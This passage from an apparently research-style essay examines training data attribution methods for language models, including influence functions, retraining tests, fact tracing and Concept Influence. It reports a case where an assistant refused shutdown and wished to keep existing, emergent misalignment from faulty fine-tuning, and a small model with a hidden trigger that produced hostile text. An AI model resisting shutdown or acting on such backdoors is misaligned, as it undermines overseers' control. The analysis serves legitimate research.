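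Rankings from different families had little in common across the models. In one test, Schoenegger and Roth checked, for random pairs of documents, whether one method's scores could predict which document another method ranked higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings. A user who switched families could therefore get a very different explanation for the same output.

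Even within the gradient family, ordinary gradient similarity and a Hessian-based score predicted each other's choices well, but their rank correlation was negligible on average. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. A less reassuring interpretation is also possible, because the test fits a separate predictor for each test input, and that predictor can learn to reverse the first method's order. The two methods might therefore agree on some inputs and give nearly opposite rankings on others, so that the correlations average out to near zero. Where the rankings are nearly opposite, one method's most helpful examples would be among the other's most harmful.

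When influence methods disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong, and even methods that agree can share an error. Disagreement also gives people some freedom to choose a convenient explanation, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that those acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the training data.

### Checking the scores against filtered training data

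Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores on cases for which they had tried to isolate the responsible training sentences. They trained GPT-2-style language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test cases that the original model got right and the matching model got wrong. In these cases, the removed sentences as a group must have mattered, unless the difference came from variation between training runs.

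The researchers tested one pattern, the use of words such as "himself", with pairs like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern. For the largest model trained on each corpus, the table gives the highest share for any of three gradient-based methods.

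| Pattern or fact | Share of the top ten containing it |
|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?", and words such as "anymore" after a negative | up to 51% |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

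BM25 does not use the model, yet all ten of its top sentences for "himself" and similar words contained the pattern. It did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests. Among the influence methods, K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, did best on grammar, and plain gradient similarity was weakest overall.

Some of the apparent misses may still have been relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn to match "boy" with "himself". For facts, only 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model contained both relevant names, while 66% contained just one. A reader who saw sentences that mentioned Paris but not France would struggle to tell that they were meant to explain why the model placed Paris in France.

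These results are better evidence than the correlations with single deletions, because removing a whole group has a larger effect. But they do not show that the ten listed sentences mattered most, since any sentence with the pattern counted as a success. Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one random seed for each amount of training data. They got good results for "himself" and for words such as "anymore" only when they used the incorrect sentence, so an ordinary explanation that ranks examples by their influence on the output alone would have done worse on these patterns.

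### Methods that follow the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) is one of a group of methods that trace how a change in an example's weight carries through training. These methods do not need to assume that the loss has a single minimum or that training reached it. Sindlinger and colleagues say that the methods promise a closer match to leave-one-out retraining, but left them out of their study because they scale poorly to many test inputs. A service that explained each output to its users would have the same problem. The methods can still misjudge large groups of examples, because they estimate the effect of a small change in weight.

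Following one training run also does not show what would have happened in another. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, which documented the noise in single deletions, proposes estimating how the training data affect the distribution of outputs across runs. Suppose a filter blocks a bank statement in 50 out of 100 training runs, but in only 20 out of 100 when one mislabelled message is removed from the training data. The explanation would be that the message raised the chance of blocking from 20% to 50%. This claim is weaker than saying that the message caused this particular filter to block the statement, but other runs could confirm it.

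### Why simulation cannot catch a false list

Even with better influence scores, retraining would still be needed, because a simulation test cannot distinguish a true list of causes from a false one. Suppose two spam filters give the same output for every possible message, and both block anything with a link. Both had the same three prize offers with links in their training data. Filter A would not have learned the rule without those offers, but Filter B learned it from a batch of forum posts and would have done so anyway. Seeing the three offers would help someone predict both filters equally well, even though the offers caused the behavior only in Filter A.

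An explanation that lists the three prize offers helps readers guess the rule and so predict both filters equally well. The list must get the same score for both in any forward or counterfactual test, whatever the control condition, because such a test only compares the reader's predictions with the filter's outputs. Yet the prize offers are causes of filter A's behaviour and not of filter B's. A developer who deleted them to repair filter B would find that it still blocked links.

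Retraining would show that a list of influential examples is false, but not whether people can learn anything from the list. A developer who claims that an explanation is both true and usable should therefore run two tests. The first is to delete the listed examples together, retrain with many random seeds, and compare the results with runs that delete the same number of random or similar examples. The second is a separate simulation test that measures what people learn from the list.

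Deleting three prize offers may change nothing if the training data contain hundreds more like them. The developer would then have to remove them all, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with their grammatical patterns. If the filter then stopped blocking links, the developer could conclude that messages like these three produced the rule, but not that these three in particular did.

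## When the cause cannot be read off a few examples

Even when retraining confirms the influence scores, a reader may learn little about the model from the top few examples. A large language model's answer can depend on thousands of documents that each contribute slightly, so any five of them account for almost none of the answer. Other examples have a strong effect that nobody would guess from their content. For instance, training on wrong sums can make a model give more malicious answers to questions unrelated to arithmetic.

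### How widely influence is spread

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* examined models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a given output, a small number of training sequences had much more influence than the rest, and influence near the top of the ranking fell roughly as a power of rank. But the total influence was spread over many sequences. According to the paper, this suggests that typical behaviour does not come from memorising a handful of texts.

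Influence can fall steeply down the ranking and still be spread across many documents. Suppose there are 5 million documents, all helpful, and the influence of the document at rank r is proportional to 1/rˢ. The exponents in the table are invented, and real rankings follow a power law only near the top.

| Exponent s | Influence of the fifth document, relative to the first | Share of total influence held by the top five |
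|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 67% |

With an exponent of 0.5, the first document has more than 2,000 times the influence of the last, but the top five account for less than a thousandth of the total. A reader who sees only those five documents cannot tell which row applies. Developers could report the top five's share of the total influence next to the list, so readers know whether it shows most of the cause or a tiny sample of it.

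A sample can still be informative if its examples have something in common. In one case from the same study, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings of words with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. One discussed how Anglican churches in the American colonies had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequences included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal is sorry that its crew must leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. According to the study, these sequences share a theme of wanting to go on living.

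A reader could learn from these stories that the model draws on fiction about survival, and might predict similar replies to other threats. But the stories also share dialogue, distress and a dramatic style, and survival stands out mainly because the reader already knows the reply. The list was also incomplete, because the study calculated influence only for the model before fine-tuning and searched only part of its pretraining data. The assistant was the fine-tuned version, and the list could not include examples from fine-tuning even if they had taught it to answer this way.

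Some features of an output may depend on more training examples than other features do. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary texts. For each generated passage, they ranked the training samples, took one training step on the top samples and measured how much the passage's probability changed in either direction. On Wikipedia, the change fell from 134% with the top sample alone to 77% with the top 20. On the literary texts, it rose from 98% to 471%. Twenty random literary samples had no more effect than one random sample, so the number of samples alone does not explain the rise.

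Berdoz and colleagues conclude that influence on style is typically spread over many samples. Their figures may not carry over to larger models, because the literary corpus had only 2 million tokens, compared with 230 million for Wikipedia, and even a single random sample changed the probability by 43%. If the difference holds, a short list of training examples would better explain why a model stated a fact than why it wrote in a particular style.

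### Documents that show a method instead of an answer

When a model solves an arithmetic problem, the influential documents might contain the answer or show how to work it out. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. For every answer, the researchers ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents by influence and checked whether the top 500 contained the answer.

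| Questions | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the collection found documents with the answer to one of the steps, but these documents had not ranked in the top 500.

The highly ranked documents often showed a procedure. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. Control questions with similar wording that required no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern, although the format of the written steps seems to have caused some of the correlation.

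Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. In the larger model, however, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning, with the top documents holding a greater share of the total than they did for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also warn that the result could be noise. For the question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to it.

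These documents come closer than most to giving readers a usable pattern. Someone who sees several explanations of how to calculate a slope can infer that the model applies the formula instead of recalling an answer. But knowing this would probably help little in a forward simulation test. Ruis and colleagues chose tasks on which the models scored at least 80%, so a reader who does the calculation correctly can already predict most of the outputs. The rest are errors, and the documents cannot show which questions the model will get wrong, because their influence is much the same on every slope question.

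The documents might help readers more in predicting the model's answer to a changed input. One influential piece of code has a special case for vertical lines, whose slope is undefined, and returns an equation such as "x = 3" for them. A reader who notices this might predict that the model will do the same when both points share an x-coordinate. A counterfactual test could compare this prediction with the model's answer and with the predictions of readers who saw only the formula. Ruis and colleagues did not run such a test.

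Their ranking covers only a small part of the pretraining data and none of the fine-tuning data. They acknowledge that rare documents outside the sample could contain the answers and have more influence, though they consider this unlikely for simple arithmetic. In a separate check, removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy more than removing random documents did. They could not repeat the pretraining without the slope documents, so the claim that these documents taught the models the procedure still depends on the scores.

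*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides some experimental support for the general idea. It trained language models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics, and found that this improved later training in several domains. Procedures can therefore help a model even when they come from data with no meaningful subject matter. Such data would be a poor explanation of an essay or program the model wrote, because a reader would see no connection between the two.

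### Stating a fact and affecting its recall

People may expect the documents that most influence a factual answer to be the ones that state the fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its pretraining data. For each of 5,415 prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", they retrieved ten passages with BM25, which matches words, and ten with TrackStar, an influence method that ignores the length of the gradients.

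| Measure | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a passage stating the fact in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average of 1 / rank of the first such passage | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Average change in the correct answer's probability after one training step on a retrieved passage | +0.83% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had two and a half times the effect on the model. In a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences, a training step on sentences already known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose, so BM25's misses don't fully explain the gap.

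Many influential passages gave the model a basis for guessing the answer. When the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor in California. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. A few passages made no sense as explanations. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics.

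The measure of effect probably favours TrackStar, because a gradient-based score predicts the effect of a small training step, and the test measures the effect of such a step. The test also shows what would change the finished model, which may differ from what originally taught it the fact. Once a model has learned a fact, passages that state the fact have small gradients, even those the model learned it from. Chang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why influential passages stated very common facts less often than moderately common ones.

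A passage that states the fact lets the reader predict the answer to that prompt, but showing it next to the prompt is label leakage. The passage about the other Alemayehu could be more useful. If the model predicts places from names, it may also answer "Addis Ababa" for people with Ethiopian names who died elsewhere, and a reader who saw the connection could predict those errors. But a single biography of a professor in California does not make the connection obvious.

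A passage that does state the fact can make a reader expect too much of the model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that a training sequence's influence fell to almost nothing when the key phrases came in the opposite order. Suppose the explanation for an answer is the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou". A reader would expect the model to complete "Ouagadougou is the capital of" correctly too, but by this finding, the sentence would have done little to teach it that.

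Chang and colleagues also looked at 1,592 prompts the model got wrong. TrackStar found a supporting passage for 28.5% of the wrong answers. Many of these answers were valid alternatives, such as "actor" instead of "comedian" for Ricky Gervais. Far more of the retrieved passages matched only part of a name, which suggests the model was often guessing.

TrackStar retrieved more passages that stated the fact a prompt asked for as models grew larger and were trained for longer. The most influential passages for a current model might therefore be easier to understand, but the trend would need testing on stronger models, because Chang and colleagues' largest model correctly answered only 32.4% of the full set of factual prompts.

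In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) study how to find the document that supports an answer when other documents look almost the same. They trained nine open models on 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events, so that the models could not have learned the facts elsewhere. They also wrote near-copies of the articles that kept the topic and much of the wording but deleted or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. The best of 11 text-search methods placed a supporting document in its top ten 37.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for a ranking model trained for the task. These averages include questions reworded to make the search harder, so the rates for plain questions are probably higher.

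The ranking model learned from answers whose sources were already known, and developers do not normally have such answers for real training data. The test also counts a document as correct because it contains the fact, without measuring its effect on the model. The near-copies were in the training text, so one could have influenced an answer even though the test counts choosing it as a mistake. Li and colleagues say that their method finds support and that causal influence is a separate question. An auditor tracing a copyright problem may need only the supporting documents, but someone trying to predict the model's guesses needs to know what else affects them.

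### How relevant the top example looks

*LoRIF* provides evidence from more recent models, though only for their fine-tuning data. It compresses gradients so that developers can store and search them for millions of training examples. To check the results, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how relevant the top-ranked training example was to each of 1,000 queries per model. On its scale, 1 meant completely irrelevant, 3 meant the same broad topic, and 5 meant a nearly identical problem or task.

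| Model | Average score | Completely irrelevant | Closely related or nearly identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 3.04 | 17.8% | 39.1% |
| Apertus-70B | 2.91 | 16.0% | 33.3% |

The judge considered about one top example in six irrelevant, and the larger model did no better than the smaller one. The two models had different training data and search settings, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. In one case, the user asked OLMo for a sentence about a riverside Japanese pub called Giraffe. The top training example was a conversation in which an assistant wrote a short poem about a lighthouse and then rephrased it. Both tasks involve writing to a brief, but it is hard to see how the poem would help a reader predict OLMo's response.

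A low relevance score does not prove that the attribution is wrong. On OLMo, the experimenters compared relevance with the effect of a training step on the retrieved examples:

| Ranking method | Relevance of the top example | Rise in the output's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 2.83 | 0.144% |
| LoGRA, an earlier influence method | 2.49 | 0.546% |
| *LoRIF* | 3.04 | 0.986% |

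Examples chosen by similarity looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had about a quarter of the effect. A developer who chose between the two methods by asking users which examples made more sense would probably end up with the one that has less influence on the model. The judge's scores also cannot replace a simulation test, because an example on the right topic may not show how the model will handle the next query.

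### Effects that the content does not reveal

Readers would sometimes reject an influential example because they cannot see its connection to the output. *LoRIF* and LoGRA both ranked the same fine-tuning example first for many different queries to OLMo, on subjects such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a consumer protection case. In it, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue and presents it as a record of a fictional future. The assistant considers the risks, adds a disclaimer and writes the monologue anyway.

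The paper suggests that the model had learned to comply with sensitive requests after adding a disclaimer. If so, the example could help someone predict the model's response to a harmful request. But a reader who was shown the monologue as the explanation for a legal analysis would probably dismiss it as an error. The pattern is visible only when results for many queries are compared. The paper's suggestion is still a hypothesis, because the experimenters did not retrain the model without the example. The example may also be one of the outliers that rank first for many unrelated inputs.

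The content of training examples differs more from their effect in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow field makes a model behave badly in others. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, studied this with four datasets. Half of each dataset was sound, and the other half contained insecure code, dangerous medical advice, extreme opinions or wrong answers to school mathematics problems, depending on the dataset. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and had an AI judge rate the models' answers from 0 to 100 on how "evil" and how sycophantic they were.

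In one of the mathematics problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The faulty solution doubles 48 instead of halving it and reaches a total of 144. A person who reads several such solutions could predict that the model will make more arithmetic mistakes, but would find no sign in them that it might also recommend violence.

Someone who knows about emergent misalignment might make that prediction, but they would be relying on that knowledge rather than on the examples. A warning that faulty training data can have this effect would be just as useful as the examples. A simulation test should therefore include a group that receives the warning without the examples.

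The effect of the insecure code depended on the model, so even a well-informed reader could not predict it from the examples alone. Kowal and colleagues found that Qwen became slightly more malicious after fine-tuning on the code, while Llama showed no misalignment. A reader who judged only by the code would have to make the same prediction for both models, and would be wrong about one of them.

The effect on Qwen was also rare enough to cause problems for a simulation test. Qwen's average evil score was about 1 out of 100, so at most about 2% of its answers can have scored 50 or higher. A reader who always predicted a harmless answer would almost always be right. The test would need to include a much higher proportion of malicious answers than the model normally gives, or measure whether readers can pick out the questions that produce them.

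In these datasets, readers can at least see that something is wrong with the examples. If they saw nothing wrong, they would have no reason to suspect the data, and only comparing retrained models could connect the examples to the behaviour. A list of such examples would explain the behaviour by Lewis's standard, but it would be no more usable than the complete training record discussed earlier.

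### Explaining with groups and concepts

Kowal and colleagues' proposed remedy is to measure influence on a general trait instead of on one piece of text. The usual score depends on the exact words of the test output, so it tends to favour training examples that share those words or their topic. Their method, Concept Influence, works as follows:

1. **Choose a concept.** The developer finds a direction v in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for an input. The direction should correspond to a trait such as malice.
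2. **Measure its strength.** The dot product of v with the activations on a test input t shows how strongly the concept is present.
3. **Score the training examples.** The gradient of this strength, c(t), replaces the gradient of the test loss in the influence formula.

**influence of z on the concept = −c(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)**

With this sign, a positive score means that giving the training example z more weight would strengthen the concept. The rest of the formula is unchanged, so the method has the same weaknesses that other influence scores have in deep networks.

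To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples from each dataset and fine-tuned the model again. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. For malice in Qwen, Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on all of them. With insecure code, the average evil score rose about tenfold.

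A simpler version of the method skips the gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with about 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It did well on medical advice and opinions but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics problems. A likely reason is that the wrong solutions do not strongly activate the concept before the model trains on them, and a person reading them would not see malice in them either. A score can detect the harm only if it accounts for how training on the example would change the model.

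The simple version worked best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations written by volunteers, which raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the simple method ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. This is useful for developers who want to filter their data, even if they never look at the examples.

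Kowal and colleagues argue that people who inspect a few of the most influential training examples may disagree about them, miss patterns or see what they expected to see. To explain the behaviour to a person, they therefore grouped the training examples using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, each with a short description. They then added up the influence of the examples in each group.

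One example is a fine-tuned model that gave violent advice on revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The groups of training examples that ordinary influence ranked highest had descriptions such as "legal terms", "tax relief" and "culinary experiences". Concept Influence's top groups included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, which fit the tone of the advice better. In a further test, removing whole groups of examples reduced malice more when Concept Influence had ranked the groups.

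The descriptions do not yet provide a usable explanation. The strongest group was about slavery and race relations, and few readers would expect a model trained on it to give violent advice on revenge. The features also came from a different model, Gemma, so the groups reflect how Gemma organises the training texts and may not match what Qwen learned from them. Finally, the groups were large. The advantage over ordinary influence was greatest after the experimenters removed between 25% and 80% of the data, and pointing to that much data is closer to describing the whole dataset than to identifying a particular cause.

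Someone must also choose the concept in advance. A developer who measures influence on malice already suspects it, so the method has the same limitation as the demonstrations in which researchers knew which fault to look for. Kowal and colleagues tried to overcome this in a small experiment with a model that wrote normal stories until a hidden trigger made it produce hostile text. They compared the model's features before and after it learned this behaviour, then measured influence on the new ones. The resulting ranking used no information about the trigger and separated the responsible training examples from harmless ones almost perfectly. But the model had only 33 million parameters, and the comparison required a copy of the model from before the change.

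Kowal and colleagues' evidence comes from retraining, and they do not report a simulation test of their group summaries. The nearest results are the small gains Poché and colleagues found with concept explanations. Those explanations did not mention training data, so the results do not show whether a summary of influential examples would help.

A direct test could give one group of readers ten influential examples, a second group the same examples with a summary of the wider set they came from, and a third group the summary alone. A fourth group would see a summary for a model with the same original parameters but different fine-tuning data. All four groups would then predict the model's answers to new questions outside the subject of the training examples. Half of those answers would be malicious and half harmless. Using such questions would keep a summary such as "malicious advice" from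 giving away the answers. If the third group did as well as the second, the summary would be the explanation and the individual examples only illustrations of it.
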